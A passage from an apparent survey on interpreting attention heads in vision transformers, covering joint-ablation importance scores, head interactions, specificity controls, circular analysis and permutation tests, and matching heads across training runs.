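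The definition of "background" is a bigger problem. Maliha and Hougen search for a mask that preserves the model's prediction when everything outside it is replaced, and keep the top 35% of pixels as foreground, rather than using labelled objects. If a model recognises a waterbird by the water, the search will tend to put the water in the foreground. The search is also roughly designed to produce a small BIG. After removing the heads, they report a background influence ratio of about 0.07, where 0.5 would mean equal reliance on both regions. This is weak evidence that the model has started to rely on objects, and masks drawn by people would give a better test.

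### Random joint ablation in video transformers

In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) address duplicate heads by removing many heads at once. They studied four video transformers, which work like ViTs but cut a video into patches that span space and time. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 learned to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2 learned to reconstruct the hidden parts. Each model has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads.

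In each trial, Yang and colleagues chose 96 heads at random, a quarter of the total, and replaced the output of each with its average over all training videos and token positions. They then averaged the model's final tokens into one vector per video, trained a new linear classifier on these vectors and recorded its accuracy. They ran 3,000 trials per model for each of two tasks. The importance of head h is

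I(h) = (1/N_h) · Σ_n 1[h ∈ S_n] · D(S_n)

where S_n is the set of heads removed in trial n, D(S_n) is the resulting drop in accuracy, and N_h is the number of trials that removed h. In words, it is the average loss over all trials in which the head was missing. Each head was missing in about 750 of them.

#### What the average detects

We can put the two duplicate heads into a model of this size. Removing both A and B costs 20 points, and removing either alone costs nothing. A third head, C, has no duplicate and costs 8 points. The other 381 heads do nothing, and the losses add up. When a trial removes A, the chance that it also removes B is 95/383, or about 25%. This gives the following scores (calculated here):

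| Head | Loss when removed alone | I(h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 8 | 9.2 |
| A or B | 0 | 6.9 |
| Any other head | 0 | 3.2 |

Even a useless head scores 3.2, because every trial also removes 95 other heads, so only the differences between scores are informative. Random joint ablation distinguishes A and B from the useless heads, which single ablation can't do. But the ranking still understates their importance as a pair. Removing A and B together causes a drop of 20 points, compared with 8 points for removing the two top-ranked heads, C and either A or B.

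#### Do the same heads matter for several tasks?

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Yang and colleagues removed the top or bottom quarter of heads. The ranking of heads comes from Action, a task with ten kinds of action. Object uses nine activities that involve instruments, Direction tests whether a model can tell if an action moves something left or right, and Outcome tests whether it can tell if an action succeeds.

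| Model | Heads removed | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | Top quarter | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA | Bottom quarter | +3.9 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| VideoMAE | Top quarter | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| VideoMAE | Bottom quarter | +6.1 | −5.2 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Top quarter | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Bottom quarter | +12.9 | 0.0 | +3.2 | +2.5 |
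| VideoMAE V2 | Top quarter | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | Bottom quarter | +8.6 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +3.2 |

Heads that matter for Action tend to matter for Object too. Yang and colleagues also ranked the heads on Object and compared the top quarter (96 heads) of each ranking. Two random sets of 96 heads would share 24 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 (calculated here). The two top quarters shared 57 heads in V-JEPA, 51 in V-JEPA 2, 46 in VideoMAE and 34 in VideoMAE V2.

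In VideoMAE V2, 34 of the top 96 heads for Action are also in the top 96 for Object, an overlap that is above chance but not large. The full rankings for the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.61 in V-JEPA. Noise in the rankings may explain part of the low correlation. Splitting the 3,000 trials for one task in half and correlating the rankings from each half would show how high the correlation could get despite the noise.

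Important heads were more common in the middle or middle-to-late layers, but in VideoMAE average importance peaked in the middle layers for Action and earlier for Object. An analyst who picks layers using one task could therefore miss the layers that matter most for another.

The Action column needs more caution than the others. Yang and colleagues describe one fixed test set per task and no separate videos for the ranking, so they seem to have ranked the heads and measured the final Action loss on the same videos (280, going by the sizes they give). If so, the ranking partly reflects chance features of those videos, which exaggerates both the loss from removing the top quarter of heads and the gain from removing the bottom quarter. V-JEPA 2 gained 12.9 points on Action without its bottom quarter but no more than 3.2 on the other tasks. Reusing the videos could have contributed to this difference,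 but heads that specifically interfere with recognising actions would produce the same pattern.

#### Refitting the classifier

Because Yang and colleagues trained a new classifier after each intervention, their importance score measures how much task information a linear classifier can still extract. If removing a head shifted every video's vector by the same amount, a classifier trained on the original vectors might fail completely, but a new one would adjust to the shift and lose no accuracy. Retraining therefore avoids some cases where a fixed classifier would make a head look more important than it is, but it doesn't show how an existing classifier would perform without the head.

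With 720 training videos for Action and vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear classifier can easily fit irrelevant details. Removing heads may remove some of those details, which may help explain why it can improve accuracy.

To see what the important heads contribute, the researchers ranked the heads in V-JEPA by importance and kept only the top or bottom half. With the top half, the vectors stayed similar to those of the full model in most layers. With the bottom half, the vectors of different videos became much more alike in the deeper layers. This could be why the same heads matter for several tasks, since a classifier for any task needs the videos' vectors to differ. It also means that a head can be important without fitting a label such as "motion head".

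#### The effect of the MLP

A head's importance also depends on what the network does with its output. For each head in V-JEPA, Yang and colleagues measured how much removing it changed the tokens immediately after the attention step, and again after the MLP in the same layer. The change after the attention step had almost no correlation with the head's importance rank (−0.05), and the change after the MLP had a weak one (−0.21). Rank 1 is the most important head, so the negative sign means larger changes went with greater importance. These weak correlations suggest that the size of a head's output is a poor substitute for an ablation.

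In a test of six layers, some heads moved far up or down their layer's importance ranking when the output of that layer's MLP was set to zero. A head's importance therefore depends partly on the MLP that follows it.

They also kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads and trained only the MLPs for one pass through a large video dataset, using V-JEPA's original objective and no labels. This partly restored performance on Action and Object. The remaining heads evidently still supplied useful information that the original MLPs hadn't fully used. The recovery doesn't show that the intact model relied on these heads, because training changed how the MLPs used their outputs.

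#### Local heads matter more together

The researchers then tried to predict importance from ten properties of each head, including attention distance, output length and depth. For unseen heads, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was at most 0.28 in V-JEPA and between about 0.36 and 0.42 in the other models. No combination of these properties can therefore replace an ablation, although heads with shorter attention distances did tend to be more important.

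Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial attention distance lowered Action accuracy by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for removing the quarter with the highest importance. The gap is 26 of the 280 test videos. That is at least about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two accuracies as independent (calculated here), so chance could explain the gap but probably doesn't. The same videos were used for ranking and testing, but this would favour the importance ranking, so it doesn't explain the gap.

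The two sets had limited overlap. As with A, B and C, the highest-ranked heads weren't the most damaging set to remove. If many local heads can do the same job, each one looks less important than the group. Removing local heads also did more damage on Action than removing the top-ranked heads in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about the same damage in VideoMAE.

Yang and colleagues suggest that local heads matter because their short steps add up over many layers. To test this, they slightly changed V-JEPA's central input token and measured how much the tokens along the edge of the 14 × 14 grid responded, first with only the more local half of the heads and then with only the more global half. In early layers, the edge tokens responded more strongly with the global half, but in deeper layers they responded more strongly with the local half.

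That supports the idea that local heads can carry information across the image, but the comparison doesn't account for how well each half of the network works overall. With only global heads, responses were weaker in general, not just at the edge. A fairer measure would divide the response at the edge by the response near the centre.

#### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

The most informative test in the study separates a head's attention pattern from the rest of its computation. For each head, Yang and colleagues averaged attention over the training videos for every offset in space and time, such as "one patch to the left in the previous time step". They then replaced the removed heads' normal attention with these fixed patterns. The heads' values still came from the current video, but where they attended no longer depended on its content.

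A fixed attention pattern is an almost perfect replacement for a head that always attends one patch to the left, but it only roughly approximates a head that follows a moving hand, because the hand's position changes.

| Heads removed from V-JEPA | Loss on Action | Share recovered with fixed patterns | Loss that remains (calculated here) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top quarter by importance | 34.3 | 27% | 25.0 |
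| Most spatially local quarter | 43.6 | 56% | 19.2 |

Removing the spatially local heads did more damage than removing the other set, but replacing their attention with fixed patterns did less. The fixed patterns preserved more than half of these heads' contribution to this task, although they don't respond to the content of the video. For the quarter of heads with the shortest attention distance in time, fixed patterns recovered 75% of the loss. This is much better evidence for a positional role than an offset map alone, because it shows that the pattern is enough to produce part of the heads' contribution.

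The top-ranked heads recovered less, which suggests that they depend more on adapting their attention to each video. Some of the remaining loss could also come from heads whose pattern is the same for every video but varies by grid position, since the replacement uses the same offsets everywhere.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used small subsets of tasks and linear classifiers, and that their interventions show the model depends on certain heads but don't fully identify the pathways involved. The results on MLPs and fixed patterns come only from V-JEPA. Image models that summarise the image in a CLS token may behave differently, because a head in those models can affect the output just by writing to that token.

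### Four kinds of relation between heads

If heads can duplicate one another or combine their effects, it makes sense to study the relations between them directly. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, describe four in OpenCLIP models, using the heads of the last four layers:

- Expert heads respond strongly to regions that matter for the task, such as letters or the outline of a shape.
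- Collaborating heads cover different parts of an object, such as a dog's ears and its eyes.
- Interfering heads respond to background that is irrelevant to the label.
- Redundant heads respond to much the same regions as other heads.

The examples for these categories are mostly attention maps, which aren't enough to establish the relations between heads. If one head covers a dog's ears and another its eyes, they may look complementary even if the model needs only the ears. To show that they collaborate, we would need to find that removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, or at least that the model uses both.

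Redundancy is also hard to demonstrate. Lu and colleagues show that ablating redundant heads barely changes the model's attention maps, while ablating the same number of random heads distorts them. But ablating heads that do nothing would give the same result. A better test would remove all the heads in a redundant group, one by one. If they duplicate each other, performance should drop only when the last one is removed.

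In ViT-B/16, the captions that describe four of the 48 heads (head 5 of layer 8 and heads 6, 8 and 11 of layer 10, counting from 0) contain the phrase "vibrant and contrasting colors", and several other captions have nearly the same meaning. These heads could be redundant, or they could respond to different colours that the captions are too vague to distinguish. Removing them one at a time and then together would help to show which is true.

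#### Removing interfering heads

Lu and colleagues removed the interfering heads they had identified in ViT-B/16 and tested the model on Waterbirds. The table gives the model's average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, both as percentages.

| Heads removed | Worst combination | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0 | 76.6 |
| Random heads, mean of five trials | 49.9 | 76.2 |
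| Interfering heads | 60.1 | 83.3 |

For the worst combination, the random trials had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the result for the interfering heads is about four standard deviations above the mean of the random trials. Removing randomly chosen heads is therefore very unlikely to have worked as well.

The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the random sets matched the selected one. If the interfering heads come mostly from the last layer, the random heads should too, and in equal numbers. The selection must also not have used the labels of the test photographs. Otherwise, the procedure could have picked heads whose removal happened to help on those photographs.

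The result agrees well with an earlier Waterbirds test by Gandelsman and colleagues, who chose heads differently but found a similar gain over similar random controls. They removed heads with location labels from a CLIP model of the same size and reached 57.5% in the worst combination, compared with 52.3% for the best of five random trials. With the mean and spread that Lu and colleagues found, the best of five random trials would average about 52.8% (calculated here).

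"Interfering" describes a head's effect on one task. Waterbirds is designed so that the background misleads the model, but heads that interfere there could be useful for recognising beaches or forests. *Causal Head Gating* (2025), which studied Llama 3 language models, also assigns roles by effect on a task. It learns a gate for every head and classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant. The label "irrelevant" can be misleading too, because if two heads are duplicates, either one's gate can be closed without hurting performance as long as the other stays open.

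Yang and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of cooperation, interference and redundancy among heads in ViTs. Only the one by Lu and colleagues is direct evidence about ViTs, because the other, by McGrath and colleagues, examined language models.

### Is the damage specific?

If removing a "colour head" also ruins the model's ability to count, the head matters but its label is doubtful. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by comparing how removing the selected heads affects the target concept and everything else. It also uses random heads from the same layers as a control.

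The image experiments use LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which passes the output of a ViT image encoder to a language model. The studied heads are in the language model, so the results don't show which heads matter in the ViT, but the same test design would work equally well there.

To choose heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues take the vectors that the language model uses to produce related words, such as the names of colours. They measure how much of the variation in each head's output these vectors account for, and select the heads with the highest share. They then invert the sign of those heads' outputs.

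Each random control set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and shares none with it. Basile and colleagues drew ten such sets per experiment. Matching by layer is important because heads in some layers matter more than others. If the selected heads were all in layer 20 and the random ones were spread over the network, a difference in their effects might only show that layer 20 is important.

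#### Relevant heads and specific heads

The clearest test of specificity used Mistral-7B, a text-only language model. Basile and colleagues selected heads for country names and asked the model general-knowledge questions. Inverting eight selected heads, 0.8% of the model's heads, noticeably lowered scores on questions whose answer was a country, while scores on other questions declined more gradually. Inverting random heads had no significant effect.

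A simpler selection method chose heads by how strongly their outputs pointed to country names on average. Inverting these heads lowered both scores equally, so they were clearly relevant but not specific to countries. Without the other questions, an analyst would have labelled the heads from both methods "country heads".

In LLaVA, inverting the outputs of 16 selected heads almost completely removed colour words from its captions for Flickr30k, a collection of photographs. Inverting other sets of heads did the same for words about sentiment and quantity, with a separate set for each. A score for how well the captions matched human descriptions stayed above 80% of its original value. One caption, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater", lost only the word "pink". Multiplying the selected heads' outputs by 5 instead made the words for each concept more frequent, by more than 60% when 32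 heads were selected.

These results are strong evidence that the heads can be used to control the model's output, but inverting a head doesn't show that the model needs it. In the dog and cat example, inverting one of two duplicate heads lowered accuracy to 50%, although removing it didn't reduce accuracy at all. Mean ablation of the LLaVA heads would better test whether the model depends on them to name colours.

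#### Heads shared between datasets

Basile and colleagues also selected heads for six image classification datasets. Inverting the top 32 heads severely reduced accuracy on all six, while inverting random heads from the same layers reduced it much less. The result was similar with 16 heads, except on DTD, a dataset of textures, where accuracy fell only slightly. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads are redundant for that task.

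Basile and colleagues then inverted the heads selected for one dataset and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell more when the datasets were related, such as two collections of satellite and aerial images. Inverting heads selected for MNIST or SVHN, which both contain digits, also reduced accuracy on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Since many signs contain numbers, they suggest that some heads contribute to number recognition in all three datasets.

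If the selected heads recognise numbers, inverting them should reduce accuracy mainly on speed limit signs, which contain digits, and less on the many warning signs that contain only a picture. If accuracy falls equally on both kinds of sign, the heads more likely respond to something that digits and traffic signs share, such as a simple shape in the middle of the image.

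## Checking that a finding is not a product of selection

An analyst who searches 144 heads for one that follows objects will always find a top-scoring head, even if none of them follows objects. To check whether that head does, we need to score it on images that weren't used to choose it and find out how well the best of the 144 would score by chance.

### Choosing and judging on the same images

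Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier because a brain scan measures around 100,000 locations and a paper can discuss only a few. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines "double dipping" as using the same data for selection and analysis when the selection criterion can influence the result. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis. The researchers don't think the main claims of all 57 are wrong, since the distortion may be small or affect only a side result.

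Selecting and testing on the same data can greatly inflate results. One demonstration used all its data to select brain locations that responded differently to different conditions, and only then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier appeared to identify which task people were doing with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. Selecting the locations without the test data reduced accuracy for the task to chance. Accuracy for the type of object people were looking at fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but exaggerated.

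A ViT produces the same attention weights every time it processes the same image, so chance affects a head's score mainly through the choice of images. Suppose all 144 heads have a true average IoU of 0.30 with labelled objects, and each head's score varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the heads' errors are independent, the best head on ten photographs will average about 0.42 (calculated here), but the same head will average 0.30 on new photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the best head would average 0.31.

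Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected locations by comparing A with D, using a properly corrected test, and then compared A with B in the same data. In 20 of 100 simulations, the region seemed to respond significantly more to A than to B. A valid test at the 5% level would give about five such results. Likewise, if we choose heads because they attend more to dogs than to background, we will tend to overestimate how much those heads prefer dogs to cats if we use the same photographs to measure it.

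Sorting heads into groups causes a similar problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a manipulation and then find that the least active ones became more active. Some of those neurons had low activity by chance in the first measurement and would have become more active without the manipulation. An analyst who sorts heads by their object scores before fine-tuning could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that fine-tuning helps weak heads.

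Selection rules that don't depend on the data avoid this bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of choosing a brain region by its anatomy. The equivalent for a ViT is to analyse every head in the last layer, as long as the analyst chose that layer before seeing the scores.

### Counting the comparisons

If no head has the property in question, a test at the 5% level will still flag about 7 of 144 heads, or 19 of 384. With 144 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9%.

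An analyst has usually tried more options than the number of heads suggests. Suppose they looked at attention from the CLS token and attention averaged over patch queries, and tried three thresholds for turning each map into a mask. With 144 heads, that makes 144 × 2 × 3 = 864 maps per image, and a 5% test would flag about 43 of them by chance. Choosing the clearest of 20 photographs for the figure raises the number of candidates to 17,280. Many of these maps are nearly the same, so they aren't independent, but the best of them will still look better than a typical one.

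Analysts can easily lose count of the measures and thresholds they have tried. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers alternating for months between preliminary plots and preliminary tests until they no longer know which came first. Recording every measure and threshold in a notebook would help.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. An analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found responses in the fish. Similarly, the 2025 paper takes a BERT model with random weights and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05.

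The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 144 heads, each p-value has to be below 0.00035. The correction is stricter than necessary when many heads behave alike, because it counts each head as a separate test.

### A worked protocol

Suppose we want to test whether a particular head follows objects, meaning that its attention moves with the object from photograph to photograph. We have 400 photographs, each with one labelled object, and a 12-layer ViT with 144 heads.

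1. Before looking at any maps, fix the measure and threshold. Here we use the CLS attention map, keep the patches that together hold 60% of the attention to patches, and compute the mask's IoU with the object.
2. Split the photographs at random into two halves of 200. Keep crops of the same photograph, near-duplicates and frames from the same video in the same half.
3. Score all heads on the first half and choose the one with the highest average IoU.
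4. On the second half, compute the head's average IoU with the correct objects. Then pair its maps with the objects from other photographs and compute the average IoU again. The difference is the head's margin.
5. Shuffle the object masks among the photographs in the second half. Compute the margin of every head with the shuffled masks, and record only the largest. Repeat this 999 times.
6. Compare the chosen head's margin with these 999 values, and plot the margins of all 144 heads.

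In symbols, with n photographs,

margin(h) = (1/n) · Σ_i IoU(h, i, i) − (1/(n(n−1))) · Σ_i Σ_(k≠i) IoU(h, i, k)

where IoU(h, i, k) compares head h's map for photograph i with the object in photograph k. In a shuffle, the first term uses the shuffled pairs and the second stays the same. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose largest margin is at least margin(h)) / (1 + number of shuffles)

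Steps 5 and 6 are a maximum-statistic permutation test. Each shuffle pairs every map with a mask that isn't its own and repeats the whole search over heads, which shows how well the best head does by chance. Every head gets the same shuffle, so two heads with nearly identical maps have nearly identical margins and amount to little more than one attempt.

#### One claim that survives and one that fails

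Here are invented results for two models. Layers and heads count from 0.

| | Model A: layer 10, head 7 | Model B: layer 8, head 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IoU on the first half | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| IoU on the second half | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| IoU with objects from other photographs | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Margin | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Largest margin in 95% of shuffles was below | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.98 |

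The claim about model A passes both checks. No shuffle produced a margin as large as 0.17 for any head, and the selected head's IoU barely fell on new photographs.

The claim about model B fails, although its head also scored well on both halves of the data. The head scores almost as well when we pair its maps with the wrong objects, so it probably attends to the middle of every photograph. Comparing it with a centre baseline would also reveal this. Splitting the data can't detect this pattern because the head would attend to the middle of new photographs too.

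A plot of the margins for all heads shows how common the selected head's behavior is. Suppose only 9 of model A's 144 heads have a margin above 0.03, and the median margin is 0.00. We can then say that head 7 follows objects, but not that attention in model A generally does.

Suppose model B also has a head with an IoU of only 0.31 but a margin of 0.08, larger than any shuffle produced. We can report that this head passed the test, because the threshold allows for a search over all 144 heads. But we found the head using the second half of the photographs, so its measured margin is probably slightly too high, and we need a third set of photographs to estimate it properly.

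#### Variations

If the analyst makes a claim only about the head from step 3, they can compare its margin with that head's own margins in the shuffles. This less strict comparison is valid because the analyst chose the head using different photographs. Claims about any other head in the plot require comparison with the maximum.

To account for trying several thresholds or query types, we can take the largest margin over all 864 combinations in each shuffle. Some combinations give noisier scores than others, so it is better to first divide each margin by its standard deviation over the shuffles.

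Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest cross-validation when there is too little data to split in half. Each round holds out a different small part of the data, makes the selection on the rest and tests it on the held-out part. Each round has to make its own selection, so different rounds may choose different heads. The final score measures how well the selection procedure works, and supports a claim about one head only if nearly every round chose it.

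#### What a small p-value leaves open

A head with a very small effect can pass if there are enough photographs. If the second half had 20,000 photographs instead of 200, the threshold would fall from 0.03 to about 0.003, so the size of the margin matters more than the p-value.

A head may also pass for a reason other than the one claimed. If its attention spreads out more in photographs with large objects, its masks will fit the correct objects better than objects from other photographs, even if the masks are in the wrong place. Shuffling only among photographs with objects of similar size removes this advantage. A head that attends to the patches with the strongest contrast could pass too, since objects often stand out from their background.

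Even an untrained network might have heads that pass, because its attention depends on patch colours and objects often differ in colour from their surroundings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a network with random weights. To claim that training produced the behaviour, we should run the same protocol on several untrained copies of the model and compare their best heads with those of the trained model. The paper also suggests randomising only one block, which can help show where the behaviour arises, or using checkpoints from partway through training, which can help show when it arises.

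### Matching heads between training runs

Passing the protocol shows that a head in one trained network follows objects. To find out whether the architecture and training method reliably produce such a head, we have to retrain the network from different random weights. We can't just look up the same head number in the second network.

The attention step adds up the outputs of its heads, so a layer computes the same function if head 3 and head 7 exchange all four of their weight matrices. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry and a second one inside each head. In a standard head, we can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the key weights, which leaves every attention score the same. Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use, restricts the second symmetry but not the first.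 Two heads can therefore behave identically even though their head numbers and individual weights differ.

Researchers match heads by comparing what they do or by properties of their weights that these symmetries don't change:

- Attention: run both networks on the same images and compare the attention matrices. These are directly comparable because both refer to the same patches.
- Output: correlate what the heads write, as *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) does for language models.
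- Weights: Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, compare the singular values of the heads' query, key and value matrices. This requires no images, but singular values leave out direction, so a head that attends to the left and one that attends to the right could look the same.

A comparison on the same images is especially important for heads in late layers, because Li and colleagues found that these heads' attention patterns change with image content.

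Once we have the similarities, we can match each head in the first run to the most similar head in the second, or we can also require each head to have a different partner.

| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

With free choice, A and B both pick C, for an average similarity of 0.875. If each needs a different partner, the best matching pairs A with D and B with C, for an average of 0.825. Free choice can test whether a type of head recurs at all, but it doesn't show that two runs contain the same set of heads. The Hungarian algorithm, which Rinaldi and colleagues use, finds the best one-to-one matching without trying every combination.

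#### How matching overfits

Picking the best match is a form of selection. Suppose unrelated heads have an average similarity of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest similarity among 12 unrelated candidates will average 0.66, and the highest among 144 will average 0.76 (calculated here, assuming independent, normally distributed values). An analyst who searches a whole network of 144 candidates for the best match to a head could therefore report a similarity of 0.76 between unrelated heads.

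Matching heads on one set of images and measuring their similarity on another removes the similarity that comes from selecting matches on a small sample. Unrelated heads can still be similar across all images, so we also need a baseline, such as the head's similarity to its best match within its own network, chosen from the same number of candidates. The claim should also concern a property that wasn't used for matching. If we match heads by their attention maps, we already expect those maps to be similar, so finding similar ablation effects would be more informative.

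A simpler form of replication is to repeat the whole protocol in every training run and count how many runs contain a head that passes. This doesn't require matching heads across runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) sets up a related comparison across nine random seeds of a small language model, testing whether candidate heads arise at similar points in training or in similar locations.

### How stable heads are across training runs

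There is little direct evidence for ViTs. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained small ViTs with a penalty on the information that each of their 36 heads writes. Under the strongest penalty he analysed in detail, only one head stayed active. Its output at each patch seemed to encode whether similar patches occurred elsewhere in the image. Copying a patch to 4, 16 and then 64 other places changed the head's output progressively more, which supports this description.

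All three random seeds produced such a head, and the heads' outputs carried much the same information. Matching heads across networks can't have inflated this similarity much, since each network had only one active head. However, even if only half of all training runs produced such a head, three runs would all produce one 12.5% of the time. The penalty also favours the information it penalises least, so ordinary ViTs with many active heads may vary more between runs.

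Walmer and colleagues found fixed-offset heads in all 20 ViTs they examined, which is indirect evidence that a type of head can recur. Their result doesn't show whether retraining the same model would produce the same number of these heads in the same layers.

#### Evidence from language models

The largest study of stability concerns language models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 architectures with 2 to 12 layers, 50 times each for the smaller ones and 5 times each for those with 12 layers. They scored head i as follows:

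stability(i) = average over other runs of max_j (average over prompts of cos(A_i, A_j))

Here A_i and A_j are the two heads' attention matrices for the same prompt, and j ranges over the heads in the same layer of the other run.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. When the researchers let heads match across layers, the trend with depth stayed the same, but the scores rose slightly. They attribute the rise to the larger number of candidates, which is the overfitting described above.

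High stability in the early layers may partly reflect similarity among the heads in each layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the first and last layers resemble each other more than heads within the middle layers do. If all eight heads in a layer attend in much the same way, each will have a close match in any other run. The architecture also guarantees some of the agreement that the score measures. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself 100% of its attention. This affects the score more when prompts are short, and stability did fall sharply as prompts got longer.

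Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that handles weight decay separately, also made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed the models' performance. The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with CKA instead of the cosine between attention matrices, so the two measurements aren't directly comparable.

We can't transfer these values to ViTs, because ViTs let every patch attend to every other patch and often have very different training objectives. The values are still a reason to be careful with claims about middle-layer heads based on a single training run.

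#### When the selection tool varies

Some methods for choosing heads also involve training. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses trained dictionaries to score heads. For CLIP ViT-B/16, retraining the dictionaries with two more seeds gave almost the same ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.989. For InternVL's image encoder, the overlap between the heads selected in two runs fell to 0.25 in the deepest selected layer, which is the overlap between two sets of five heads that share only two.

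Both tests used one fixed encoder, so they show whether the tool chooses heads consistently, not whether a new CLIP model would have the same heads. In InternVL, changing the selected heads also had no effect on the model. The paper suggests that where the selection is unstable, there may be no localised circuit.

### The same component on different datasets

A component can also seem to have a clear meaning that holds only for one dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events. In novels, some described people taking out documents, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

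Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four text collections. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, compared with 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special role.

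Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest in the same direction can be about songs in one collection and historical events in another. Some directions followed a concept across several collections, and others in only one.

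The same could happen with a ViT head that attends to small, high-contrast regions. It might pick out eyes in bird photographs and road signs in street scenes. An analyst who had only the bird photographs could call it an eye head, and that label would pass our split-sample test on new bird photographs.

A second dataset needs to differ from the first in a way that matters for the label. LOST's best head kept its lead on three datasets, but all three contain everyday photographs, so we can't infer from this what the head does with drawings or medical scans. Random directions are also a useful control. If we describe a head by the images that most affect its output, we should describe some random directions in the same output space the same way, without knowing which is which.

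### Do exploratory studies need these tests?

One objection is that strict tests would discourage people from looking for interesting behaviour, which is the purpose of a case study. Someone who presents one surprising attention map may not be claiming anything about other images or models. The objection has some merit, because one map is enough to show that a head can attend that way.

Captions usually generalize beyond the image shown. "This head follows objects" is a claim about other images too, so the image that suggested it can't also confirm it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise distinguish exploring data from confirming a hypothesis. They reject circular analysis even for purely descriptive purposes, because it distorts effect sizes as well as statistical tests. An exploratory study without independent data should therefore present its finding as a hypothesis.

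Confirming a finding is also much easier than in neuroscience, where a new brain-imaging experiment needs volunteers and scanner time. Running a published ViT on another 200 labelled photographs takes little effort. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so it is reasonable to limit a claim to one named checkpoint.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge how much selection contributed to a finding if the report gives:

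- the exact checkpoint, and whether layers and heads count from 0 or 1;
- how many heads, layers, query types, thresholds and datasets the analyst examined, including any they dropped;
- the selection rule, the images it used, and whether the analyst fixed it before seeing the maps;
- the number of images in the test set, how the analyst kept it separate, and the chance baseline;
- the scores of all heads on the test set, with the selected ones marked;
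- the number of training runs, and how the analyst matched heads between them;
- any datasets on which the head behaved differently.

Showing uncorrected and corrected results side by side helps. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the only figure in the dead salmon study showed the uncorrected result, and that many readers misunderstood the message even though the text repeated it. If a figure must include a circular result, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend marking it there so that readers don't draw conclusions from the biased part.
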